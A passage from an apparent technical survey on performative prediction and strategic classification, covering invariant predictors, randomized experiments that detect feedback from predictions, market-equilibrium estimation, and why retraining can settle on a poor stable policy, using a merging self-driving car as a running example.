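The gauge and the switch would still fail an invariance test. If the follower set the switch to 1 only when Y was 1, the switch would reveal the outcome, and the best prediction from the two readings would change. But the fixed predictor's error would stay low. A failed test therefore means the relation has changed, but predictions based on it may still be accurate.

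### Simulated followers

Kühne and colleagues simulated games on the five-feature graph, repeating each experiment ten times. The follower could shift X₁ and X₄ by at most b, using neural networks trained either to maximize the leader's squared error or to minimize the average prediction.

In the linear version, Y = X₁ + 0.8X₂ plus noise with variance 0.16, so 0.16 is also the error of the parent-based predictor. The scan-like feature is X₃ = 1.2Y plus noise with variance 0.25. To find how much it helps, we can add up how precisely each source determines Y:

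1/0.16 + 1.2²/0.25 = 12.01.

The stable blanket's error is the inverse, about 0.083. Neither error changes when the follower shifts X₁ or X₄.

The same calculation gives the error of a predictor that uses all five features. The table assumes that the follower shifts X₄ by the same amount for everyone. A follower who tailors the shift to each case can increase the error more.

| Shift in X₄ | Causal parents | Stable blanket | All five features |
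|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.35 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. The predictor that used everything did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as b grew. An insurer with good reason to think that applicants can hardly alter their reports would do better to use those reports.

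In a nonlinear version, the leader had to learn each predictor from data, and the error of the two invariant predictors rose slightly with b. For the causal parents, the whole increase came from errors in the fitted model, because the follower could move cases to regions where the model was poor. For the stable blanket, model errors caused only about a fifth of the increase. The rest arose because the follower moved cases to regions where X₃ was less informative about Y. More training data made both invariant predictors steadier but didn't fix the predictor that used all the features.

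### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical device called the light tunnel, a computer-controlled box with a colored lamp and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The task was to use the lamp's three color settings and the four readings from the second and third positions to predict whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded 12,500.

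The follower could influence only the third pair of sensors, by adjusting a small infrared lamp and a polarizing filter according to the outcome. In the three training environments, with 10,000 observations each, the third infrared sensor strongly predicted the outcome. In some of the 49 candidate environments, the lamp and filter adjustments reversed the training pattern. In successive tests, the follower could choose from the 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 environments closest to a reference setting. It tried each available environment on 500 observations and chose the one with the lowest average prediction.

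The device's documentation gives a partial causal graph. In most training environments, sensor readings were still correlated after accounting for the color settings, which would not happen if the graph were complete. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If so, the second pair of sensors also provides information about the outcome and belongs in the stable blanket, which would otherwise contain only the color settings.

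A method that didn't use the graph reached the same answer. It tested all 128 subsets of the seven features for good prediction and for invariance across the training environments. Only one passed both tests, and it contained the color settings and the second pair of sensors.

This predictor had the lowest error whenever the follower could choose from at least five environments. The follower could noticeably lower the average prediction only when the leader used all seven features, and the seven-feature predictor had the highest error when the follower could choose from many environments.

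The experiment is good evidence that the method can work with real sensors and an imperfect graph. But the device recorded the outcome before the follower acted, so the follower couldn't alter it. The mistake in the graph was also fairly harmless, since it would only have led the leader to leave out two useful sensors. If the graph had instead omitted an effect of the polarizer on those sensors, the leader might have relied on readings that the follower could manipulate.

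### Invariance that ends at deployment

Kühne and colleagues caution that even unlimited training data doesn't guarantee that their search will find the stable blanket, because an invariance test covers only the training environments.

They give an example where the outcome Y is random with variance 1, and the features are

X₁ = δ + Y + noise and X₂ = δ + noise,

where the noise terms also have variance 1. Only δ differs between training environments, and it cancels in X₁ − X₂. The predictor (X₁ − X₂)/3 therefore has the same squared error, 2/3, in every training environment, and it passes several kinds of invariance test. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives 0 and has an error of 1.

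After deployment, a follower replaces X₁ with pure noise and leaves X₂ alone. If δ = −1, the first predictor's error doubles to 4/3. Every training environment had shifted both features together, so the tests couldn't show what would happen if only one changed.

However, a follower who wants low predictions wouldn't make this change, because it raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3. The leader would then do better with the first predictor, even though its worst-case bound is higher. The leader can only take advantage of this if it knows what the follower wants.

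### Learning the causes

To use any of these guarantees, the leader must know which features cause the outcome and which are its effects. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that designers need similar knowledge to encourage real improvement. In one example, an employer rewards applicants for contributing to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the reward improves applicants' skill, but if skilled people just tend to contribute more, it may only produce more contributions. The same records could fit either explanation.

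The proof assumes a procedure that either finds a classifier that leads people to improve or reports that none exists. Suppose two variables, A and B, are directly connected, B is the outcome, and people can change A without effort but find everything else too hard to change. If A causes B, a classifier can reward people for changing A in a way that improves B. If B causes A, changing A has no effect on B, so the procedure must report that no such classifier exists. Running the procedure once therefore reveals the direction of one arrow, and repeating this for every connection gives the whole causal graph. Observational data generally can't reveal all these directions, so the procedure must have obtained causal knowledge from another source.

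The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. Miller and colleagues say that good incentives are still possible despite the result, but that designers are unlikely to create them without some causal reasoning.

A policy can create good incentives even if it scores people on effects of the outcome. If knowing how to program makes contributing much easier, people may learn to program even when an employer scores only their contributions. Their response depends on how hard each action is as well as on the causal graph.

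Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, obtain causal knowledge by varying the rule itself. They consider a university that predicts college grades y from features x, such as test scores:

y = θ*·x + o,

where θ* contains the causal effects and o contains everything else, such as family background. Background can raise both test scores and college grades, so an ordinary regression may find an effect of test scores where there is none.

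Suppose the university changes how much weight it gives to test scores, without regard to who is applying. Applicants respond to a heavier weight by preparing more, and average scores rise by 50 points. If their later college grades rise by 0.05 points on average, then each additional test point raises grades by 0.001 points. If grades don't change, test scores have no effect on them. The rule is an *instrument*, something that changes the features for reasons unrelated to the applicants' backgrounds. With several features, a two-stage regression first estimates how the rule changes the features, then relates those changes to the outcome.

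Harris and colleagues tested their method on a partly simulated admissions dataset in which they had set the effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression wrongly found an effect, and their method did not. The method requires that the rule influence the outcome only through the recorded features. They point out that this requirement fails in an earlier model where people can also change unrecorded causes of the outcome, such as how safely they drive. The method would also fail if the university changed its rule whenever the mix of applicants changed, because the rule would then be related to applicants' backgrounds.

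*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) uses a sequence of rules to find the graph itself. With ten features, this takes about ten rounds for one class of costs and at most 45 for a broader class. Yan and colleagues assume that the institution already knows which variables are directly connected and that no hidden causes link them. As in the other models, people can't change the outcome directly.

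### Drivers who change the outcome

In the merge example, this last assumption fails. The outcome is whether a driver yields to a push, and drivers change how often they yield even if the speeds, distances and road are the same. There is therefore a direct arrow from E to Y that no choice of recorded features can block, so neither the causal parents nor any larger set gives an invariant prediction.

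Varying p doesn't make the policy a valid instrument either. Suppose the engineers want to know how many clean merges each push produces. When p rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of all merges in which the car pushes and the driver yields rises from 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% to 60%. Dividing this 0.225 increase by the 0.5 increase in p gives 0.45 clean merges per push. This is lower than the actual success rate of a push, which is 75% under the old policy and 60% under the new one, because the extra pushes also made drivers less willing to yield to the pushes the car would have made anyway.

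Some relationships stay fixed, but they don't solve the engineers' problem. The physics is fixed, but the car usually has to commit before it is clear whether the driver will yield. If the car can wait until it detects the gap opening, the gap becomes a causal parent that drivers can alter, as applicants could alter their smoking. The response rule y(p) is also fixed, but the engineers have observed it at only one value of p.

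The worst-case bound also doesn't help if drivers may choose any yield rate. The prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error is then 50%, regardless of the records, and a verifier that allowed for every such response could approve only a car that never pushes.

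## Experiments that detect a response to the policy

To narrow down the possible responses, the engineers need evidence of how people respond. They can get some by randomly varying the system's predictions or actions and recording what follows. What they learn depends on whether they randomize single predictions or whole policies.

### Why past predictions are a poor comparison

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its predictions affect who defaults. In its records, 30% of the applicants it predicted would default did so, compared with 5% of the others. The predictions of default may have led to high interest rates, which made the loans harder to repay. But the records would look the same if the predictions had no effect and the model was just good at identifying risky applicants.

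*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out that training a classifier makes the two groups as different as possible, so this comparison will often find an effect where there is none. Comparing only applicants with the same features doesn't help if the model is deterministic, because those applicants all received the same prediction. If a coin toss decides the prediction instead, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

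### Randomizing predictions before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl's method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, applies this idea while an institution is still collecting its training data.

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1.
2. Act on the prediction and record the outcome, which is also 0 or 1.
3. Count the outcomes in each group.
4. Use a chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test to check whether the outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain.

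This experiment doesn't require a trained model, but the institution has to act on random predictions. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates at random, which current regulation prohibits, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the shares of cases with outcome 1 after a prediction of 0 and of 1. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs

N = χ² [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

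cases, where χ² is the critical value of the test, 3.841 at the 5% level. They derive this by putting the expected counts into the chi-squared statistic, setting the result equal to the critical value and solving for N. Real counts vary around the expected ones, so with N cases per group the statistic will exceed the critical value only about half the time. An institution that wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect should replace 3.841 with 7.84, which is the (1.96 + 0.84)² from the merge example's power calculation.

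| Outcome rates | Cases per group, formula | Cases per group, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 190 | 390 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 19,200 | 39,200 |

For a given budget, some differences in outcome rates will be too small for the test to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates where this happens *regions of indistinguishability*. For example, with 1,000 cases per group and outcome rates near 50%, the test will miss a difference of 6 percentage points more than a fifth of the time. They suggest that if randomizing is also costly or unethical, deploying a model at all may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect the effect.

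The researchers found no dataset made for studying this problem, so they adapted one from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items on the left, center or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a statistically significant difference to clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples with N set to 100,000. The experiment is a fair test of the statistical method, but it doesn't show whether people respond to predictions about them, because it only varied where items appeared on a page.

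The method compares overall outcome rates, so opposite effects can cancel. If a favorable prediction made half of the borrowers more likely to repay and the other half less likely by the same amount, the two rates would be equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore accept that a negative result doesn't rule out an effect unless predictions affect everyone in a similar way. They also leave out delayed outcomes, which would be a serious problem for a lender whose loans run for years.

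### Alternating labels on a checkerboard

Predictions can also change which cases arrive later. If a lender approves a certain kind of borrower, similar people may hear about it and apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a three-stage method, CheckerBoard detection, to find such feedback in a stream of cases.

In the first, the method splits the range of a feature into regions and imposes a prediction on each, regardless of what the deployed model would have predicted. With two income regions, the lender might predict repayment for everyone in the lower half and default for everyone in the upper half. The method swaps the two labels after each *trial*, which is a fixed number of cases, until the experiment ends.

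The second stage compares the start and end of each trial, by default the first and last 100 of 1,000 cases. Among cases with the same imposed prediction, it calculates how much the shares of correct and incorrect predictions changed. If approved borrowers who repay attract others like them, the share of correct predictions of repayment will rise.

The third stage pools these changes across trials and uses a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to check whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions. Swapping the labels helps separate feedback from outside change, because an outside change is unlikely to reverse each time the labels do. But if cases happen to drift from one region to the other during a trial, the method can wrongly register this as feedback.

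In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method detected strong feedback reliably and did better with longer trials, which gave the feedback more time to build up. When there was no feedback, it falsely reported it in 0% to 20% of runs, although each test had a nominal error rate of 1%. A likely reason is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes the two sets of numbers it compares are independent, but among cases with the same imposed prediction, the share of incorrect predictions falls by exactly as much as the share of correct ones rises. With this dependence, a nominal 1% test has a true error rate of about 7%, and with only 50 runs per setting, the observed rate could easily be twice that.

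An institution would want its own model to handle most cases, but this weakens the experiment. When the other cases went to a model that predicted at random, detection remained good until that model handled more than about 75% of all cases. When they went to a model with a fixed threshold, detection had already dropped noticeably at 25%. The threshold model caused feedback of its own, and the stream of cases soon stopped changing. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the experiment has to detect the feedback before the model reaches a stable state. They suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

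The method also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to one class. A formula generated all the feedback in these tests, even when the cases were real, so it isn't clear how long a trial should be in practice. The method also requires the institution to make many predictions it knows are probably wrong.

### Learning from predictions that nobody randomized

Some institutions can't randomize but have recorded every prediction. If the model is deterministic, they can't in general use those records to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it, as the example with ŷ = x showed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify two exceptions, both assuming that the features and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome.

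The first applies when the deployed model is more complicated than the natural relation between features and outcome. Suppose the outcome is ax + bŷ and the model predicts ŷ = x². The recorded outcomes then follow ax + bx², so any curvature must come from the prediction, and measuring it gives b. This works only if we know that the natural relation is a straight line. A natural relation with the same curvature would produce identical records even if the prediction had no effect.

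In the second exception, the model's predictions are discrete. If a bank gives a lower interest rate to everyone with a score of at least 620, applicants at 619 and 621 are almost the same but get different rates. A jump in repayment at 620 then measures the effect of the lower rate, provided everything else changes smoothly there. To apply the result to applicants far from 620, the bank must also assume that the effect is the same for everyone. The comparison fails if applicants game the score, because many of those just above 620 will have moved there on purpose.

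Adding a little randomness to the predictions makes these assumptions less important. Some institutions already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, and in simulations based on US census data, small amounts of noise were enough to recover the effect from 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, the error grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's. In the case where the effect cannot be recovered even in theory, forecasts for a new model were worse with the recorded prediction as an input than without it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small, gradual updates to a model, which would rule out a jump from p = 0.5 to p = 1.

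### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

The owner of a deployed model usually wants to know whether its predictions are still accurate, but the feedback can distort the answer. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will return unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one.

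For example, suppose 40% of the patients flagged as high-risk would return without a follow-up, and 20% would return with one. If clinicians schedule follow-ups for 80% of them, only 24% return, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The hospital can correct for this by weighting the patients who had no follow-up. Of 100 flagged patients, 20 have no follow-up, and 8 of those return. Each of the 20 counts as five patients, so the estimate is 40 returns per 100. This works if the 20 resemble the other 80 in every way that affects whether they return, which randomizing the follow-ups would ensure.

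The model in the study predicts a separate risk for each treatment, which makes monitoring easier. A patient's risk under a given treatment can stay the same when clinicians change how often they choose that treatment. Clinicians are the responders here, and recording their decisions serves the same purpose as recording whether drivers tried to yield.

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for an alarm, each with randomized treatment or with treatment chosen by clinicians.

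| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions if treatment is random | Further assumptions if clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| How often positive and negative predictions are right, on average | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome; a preliminary study measures how clinicians choose |
| The same, within chosen subgroups | Same as above | Same as above |
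| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | None | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome |

They tested all six procedures in 12 simulated settings. Partway through each one, the risk of return rose by 10% or 20% for patients with one of the treatments, either in the whole population or in a subgroup. A naive procedure that ignored the model's influence on treatment detected the change fastest when it affected the whole population, partly because deploying the model had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy. In some other settings, it was among the slowest.

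Of the six procedures, those that looked for overly extreme risks consistently detected the change best, and randomizing treatment made little difference to them. For the other criteria, randomizing helped when the change affected patients who had a follow-up, because clinicians rarely chose follow-up in the simulation. It slowed detection when the change affected the other patients. Feng and colleagues consider checking for extreme risks without randomizing a reasonable choice for this hospital. However, alarms from this check are harder to interpret because the model may have been poorly calibrated in some small subgroup from the start. The hospital also can't verify that it has recorded everything that influenced clinicians' decisions.

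### One person's prediction and everyone's rule

A randomized prediction shows what happens when one person receives a different prediction and everyone else carries on as before. Deploying a new model changes everyone's predictions at once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the difference as

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))],

where "do" means that someone sets a value from outside. On the left, the institution deploys the model f_new for everyone. On the right, only person i receives its prediction. The two can differ whenever people influence one another.

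*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) illustrates this with a college subsidy, an example from James Heckman and co-authors. In a small trial, the subsidy makes college cheaper for a few hundred people and does not change graduate wages. If every school-leaver receives it, more people graduate, employers can pay graduates less, and college becomes less attractive. In one setting that Heckman and co-authors analyzed, ignoring this change in wages would make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of about ten.

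Randomizing individual pushes can't measure how drivers respond to the merging car's policy, because they react to how often it pushes overall. The operator needs to hold p at different values, each for long enough that drivers notice.

The operator could use p = 0.45 in some cities and p = 0.55 in others, which should make the yield rates differ by 3 percentage points. If the only random variation came from individual pushes, about 3,260 pushes at each value would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if local conditions also make yield rates vary between cities with a standard deviation of 3 points, the operator needs about 16 cities at each value, even with millions of pushes per city. Wager and Xu make the same point about a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has an effective sample size of at most 100 if it randomizes by country.

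Comparing each city with its own earlier yield rate would remove the lasting differences between cities, though not local changes such as new roadworks. Drivers who travel between cities would still blur the comparison.

Varying p over time requires only one city but is slow. If drivers close 1% of the gap to their new yield rate each day, they need about 230 days to close 90% of it, so the operator could change p only about once every eight months. Outside conditions also change over time, and Wager and Xu note that a change from rain to sunshine can affect a ride-sharing platform's profit more than any change it makes to drivers' pay. CheckerBoard detection partly avoids this problem by holding a rule fixed for a whole region of cases and then swapping it many times, but it works only for responses that develop within a single trial.

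### Small random changes in a market

In some markets, an institution can learn how participants would respond to a general change without making that change. Wager and Xu consider a platform that wants to know how many more suppliers, such as drivers, would work if it raised everyone's pay. If it raises pay for only a few, their response will overstate the effect of a general raise, which would attract more suppliers and leave less work for each.

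Their method pays each supplier p plus or minus a small amount, decided by coin toss. The average pay stays the same, so the market hardly changes. Comparing suppliers gives Δ, the change in one supplier's probability of working per unit of pay while the market stays as it is. The platform then uses a model of the market to work out the general response. Let μ be the share of suppliers who work and q(μ) the amount of work each of them gets. In a simple version where suppliers decide based on their expected earnings p·q(μ), a general raise changes μ at the rate

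μ′ = Δ / (1 − pΔq′(μ)/q(μ)).

When more suppliers work, each gets less work, so q′ is negative and μ′ is smaller than Δ. Suppose a fixed amount of work is shared equally, and a 1% raise for one supplier makes that supplier 1% more likely to work. The denominator is then 2, so a 10% raise for everyone would attract about 5% more suppliers, rather than the 10% we would expect from the individual comparison.

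This works because suppliers affect one another only through the total number working. Wager and Xu also assume that the market is large, that suppliers correctly anticipate how much work they will get and ignore their own effect on the total, and that the platform knows how the amount of work depends on supply and demand. In their simulation, the method lowered pay from 30 to a nearly optimal 17. Trying a different pay level for everyone each day also found a good level, but at a much higher cost.

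Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, extend the idea to markets where people affect one another through prices. They separate the *direct effect* of a treatment on the person who receives it from its *indirect effect* on everyone else. An ordinary randomized trial measures only the direct effect. To find the indirect one, the experimenter also makes small random changes to the price each person faces, for example through fees, and measures how outcomes and demand respond. With a single good, the indirect effect is

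−(change in outcome per unit of price) × (effect of treatment on excess demand) / (change in excess demand per unit of price),

where excess demand is demand minus supply.

Suppose a training program raises freelancers' earnings by $30 a week at current prices, and each trained freelancer offers four more hours. Excess demand falls by four hours per person. If excess demand also falls by two hours per person for each $1 rise in the hourly price, training everyone lowers the price by $2. If each $1 drop in the price costs a freelancer $10 a week, the indirect effect is −$20. The trial would measure a gain of $30, but training everyone would raise earnings by only about $10.

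Munro and colleagues assume that people influence one another only through prices that balance supply and demand. Freelancers who taught each other what they had learned would violate this assumption. They also assume that the market is large and has a single equilibrium price, and that average outcomes and demand change smoothly with prices. The sum of the two effects is exactly the effect of treating slightly more people, but only approximates the effect of treating everyone.

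*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) applies the approach to people who respond strategically to a selection rule. A college with a fixed number of places scores applicants on their grades and test results, and each year's applicants respond to the previous year's admission threshold. If the college gives test results more weight, applicants prepare more, scores rise, and the college must raise the threshold to avoid admitting too many. The effect of the new weight therefore includes the effect of the higher threshold.

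To measure both, the college randomly makes small changes to the weights and the threshold for each applicant. It estimates how the changes to each affect applicants' scores and later outcomes, then combines these estimates to predict the effect of changing the weights for everyone, once the threshold has settled. Sahoo and Wager assume that applicants look only at last year's threshold, affect one another only through it, and can't control their scores exactly. They tested the method on simulated responses combined with data from a 1988 survey of US students. A real college would have to tell each applicant a slightly different rule, and applicants would probably object.

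For the merging car, drivers' expectations correspond to the price, and the engineers can't adjust those with a fee. If the car could recognize regular commuters, the engineers could randomly assign them to two groups and have the car push at 45% of merges with one group and 55% with the other. But if each encounter moves a driver's estimate only one hundredth of the way, a commuter who meets the car once a week would need almost two years to make 63% of the adjustment. The comparison would also miss what drivers learn from the news or each other. Even if the experiment worked, it would measure the slope of y(p) only near p = 0.5, and the engineers would still have to assume that the slope stays the same up to p = 1.

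## What data from a performatively stable point can establish

An operator who can't experiment with whole policies may have data only from the policy at which retraining settled. These data tend to look good, because the world model predicts them well and refitting it changes nothing. But saying that such a policy "works" can mean several things, and the data support only some of them.

### Four claims about a settled policy

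The car's retraining settled at p = 0.5, where drivers yield to 75% of pushes and the car earns 0.125 per merge. Its engineers could make any of the following claims.

| Claim | What it means for the car | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the world model is accurate under the current policy | Drivers yield to 75% of pushes | Yes |
| Stability: nothing else does better on the current data | If drivers kept yielding to 75% of pushes, no other p would earn more | Yes |
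| Nearby prediction: similar policies would behave as predicted | At p = 0.45, the car would earn 0.124 | No, it would earn 0.137 |
| Optimality: no other policy would do better once deployed | No other p would earn more after drivers adapt | No, p = 0.364 would earn 0.145 |

Enough data from p = 0.5 can establish accuracy and stability, because both concern only the data produced at that value. Prediction at nearby values of p and optimality depend on how drivers would treat a car with a different p, which we cannot learn from records at p = 0.5, however many we collect.

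The three response rules that fit the car's records equally well each have a different best policy.

| Yield probability | Earned at p = 0.5 | Best p | Earned at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.3p | 0.125 | 0.364 | 0.145 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 + 0.3p | 0.125 | 1 | 0.3 |

All three rules make p = 0.5 stable, so its stability doesn't show whether the car should push less, push every time or stay as it is.

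Accuracy and stability don't imply each other either. At p = 0.2, engineers who measure the yield rate correctly have an accurate world model, but the best policy on their own data is p = 0.68, so p = 0.2 isn't stable. Conversely, suppose drivers yield to 85% of pushes by day and 65% by night, the car merges equally often in each, and the engineers only consider policies that use the same p at all hours. Stability is relative to the policies being compared, so p = 0.5 is stable here because none of these policies beats it on their data. But their single yield rate of 75% is wrong both by day and by night.

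### Checking for stability

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test for stability.

1. Collect data while the current model or policy is in use.
2. Find the one that would do best on those data.
3. Compare the two. If the current one does at least as well, it is stable.

To check whether a policy is stable, the engineers only need enough data collected after drivers have adapted to it. They don't need to know how drivers respond to other policies. At p = 0.45, drivers yield to 76.5% of pushes, and the best policy on that data is p = 0.53. The standard error of this refitted value is about 0.085 with 100 pushes, which is too large to distinguish p = 0.45 from a stable policy, but it falls to 0.0085 with 10,000 pushes, which is easily small enough.

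If a policy passes, the data don't refute its optimality, which is much weaker than confirming it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, as do Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Someone who voices an opinion in an echo chamber is reassured and hears nothing that challenges it, so they don't learn whether it is reasonable anywhere else. Similarly, the engineers keep p = 0.5 because drivers yield 75% of the time, which is itself the drivers' response to p = 0.5.

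### What the current data leave out

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The operator can estimate only the first term. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from people's response to the new model.

Moving the car from p = 0.5 to p = 0.364 would raise its earnings by about 0.02 per merge and reduce conflicts from 25% to 21% of pushes. An estimate from current data would instead show earnings falling from 0.125 to 0.116 per merge, because it leaves out the 0.030 gained when drivers yield more often to a car that pushes less. Engineers relying on that estimate would reject a policy that earns more and is safer, even though they had analyzed the current data correctly.

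The loss in this example is modest, at about 14% of what the best policy earns. It can be far larger.

### Retraining toward the worst policy

Miller and colleagues prove that a stable model can be the worst one available, even when the loss function is well behaved and retraining converges. In their example, deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + γθ²/2.

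The best model for a given z is βz/γ. Since z = εθ, each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, θ shrinks toward 0, which is the only stable point. But substituting z = εθ into the loss gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the risk is highest at 0. For any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the point of greatest performative risk.

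With β = γ = 1, this is the merging car's loss function, so we can translate the example into traffic. Suppose drivers yield with probability 0.5 + 0.375p, which corresponds to ε = 0.75, so they make way more often for a car they expect to proceed than for a timid one. The operator starts at p = 0.8.

| Round | Share of merges with a push, p | Earnings predicted from the last round | Earnings once drivers adapt | Conflicts per push |
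|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | – | 0.160 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 33.1% |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 37.3% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In every round, the engineers predict an improvement but get a loss. Drivers yield less to a less assertive car, so pushing looks less worthwhile and the next policy pushes even less. Once the car has stopped pushing, a few test pushes succeed only half the time, which seems to confirm that it shouldn't push. This policy passes the stability check, but every other value of p would earn more. A car that always pushed would earn 0.25 per merge, with conflicts in only 12.5% of pushes.

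An operator who kept the whole table would notice that earnings were half the prediction every time, and could go back to p = 0.8. Someone who inherited only the final policy and its records would find nothing wrong with the policy.

The gap here is limited to 0.25 because p can't exceed 1. Miller and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large if θ has a wide enough range.

They also prove that if ε is below γ/(2β), the performative risk is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point and no other dips. An operator who could measure the effect of small policy changes could then reach the optimum by following the slope. The proof assumes the usual smoothness and curvature of the loss, plus a condition called *mixture dominance*. Under this condition, when the model halfway between any two models is deployed, any fixed predictor's average loss on the resulting data is no higher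 than on an equal mixture of the data the two models produce. The same must hold for other weightings. Linear yield rules like the ones above satisfy this condition.

Even with a convex risk, the stable point and the optimum can differ. The threshold also doesn't depend on the direction of the response. The original drivers, who yield with probability 0.9 − 0.3p, have ε = 0.6, which is in the same range as the bad example. But they yield less to a pushier car, so the performative risk is 1.1p² − 0.8p, which is convex. For the drivers who make way, it is −0.25p², which is concave. An engineer who knew only how strongly drivers respond couldn't tell which case applied, and records from the stable point don't show even that strength.

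### How far the optimum can be

Perdomo and colleagues give a bound on the distance between any stable point and any optimum:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

It holds if the loss is γ-strongly convex in the model, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z. To see why, let d be the distance between the two points.

1. On the stable point's own data, the optimum's loss is higher than the stable point's by at least γd²/2, because the loss curves upward from its minimum.
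2. On the data that the optimum produces, its loss is no higher than the stable point's loss on the stable point's data. Otherwise it wouldn't be optimal.
3. The change of data must therefore lower the optimum's loss by at least γd²/2. But it can lower the loss by at most L_z εd, so d is at most 2L_z ε/γ.

For the merging car with the original drivers, L_z and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.6, so the optimum lies within 1.2 of the stable point. This bound is uninformative because p ranges only from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.136. The bound becomes useful when people respond weakly. If drivers yielded with probability 0.9 − 0.025p, the bound would be 0.1 and the actual distance would be about 0.035.

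Miller and colleagues point out that the bound is also uninformative throughout the range where their example goes wrong. An operator also needs ε to compute the bound, so to certify that a stable policy is nearly optimal, the operator must already know how strongly people respond to other policies.

Some results on finding the optimum assume that this gap does not exist. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) relaxes the curvature requirement of Miller and colleagues, but its main theorems assume that the optimal model is also stable. For the car, that would require drivers' response to a small change in p to have no effect on earnings.

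### Forecasts that come true

Predictions that remain correct after people have reacted to them seem to be only weak evidence that a model deserves trust. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a published forecast can still come true even when people react to it.

Let R(ŷ) be the outcome when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ can't be negative at ŷ = 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and it can't be positive at ŷ = 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true when published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument by noting that you can't draw a line from the left side of a square to the right without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

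The proof does not depend on whether the outcome is good, and more than one forecast may come true. For example, a regulator might publish the share of a bank's depositors it expects to withdraw their money. Suppose 5% withdraw if the forecast is 20% or less, 95% withdraw if it is 80% or more, and the share rises linearly between those points. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would each be exactly right if published, but publishing 95% would destroy the bank.

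Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate public forecasts aren't only possible but also easy to find, and that R doesn't even need to be continuous if the forecaster may randomize. The result covers cases where a prediction about a person can change that person's outcome but not the features behind it. (Drivers who respond to how the car treats everyone fall outside this setting.) Its standard of accuracy uses a collection of tests. For each test c, the average of

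c(x, ŷ)(y − ŷ)

must be close to zero, where x is the person's features, ŷ the prediction and y the outcome. If c is always 1, predictions only have to be right on average overall, which is the 1954 standard. If c is 1 for women over 60 and 0 for everyone else, predictions have to be right on average for women over 60.

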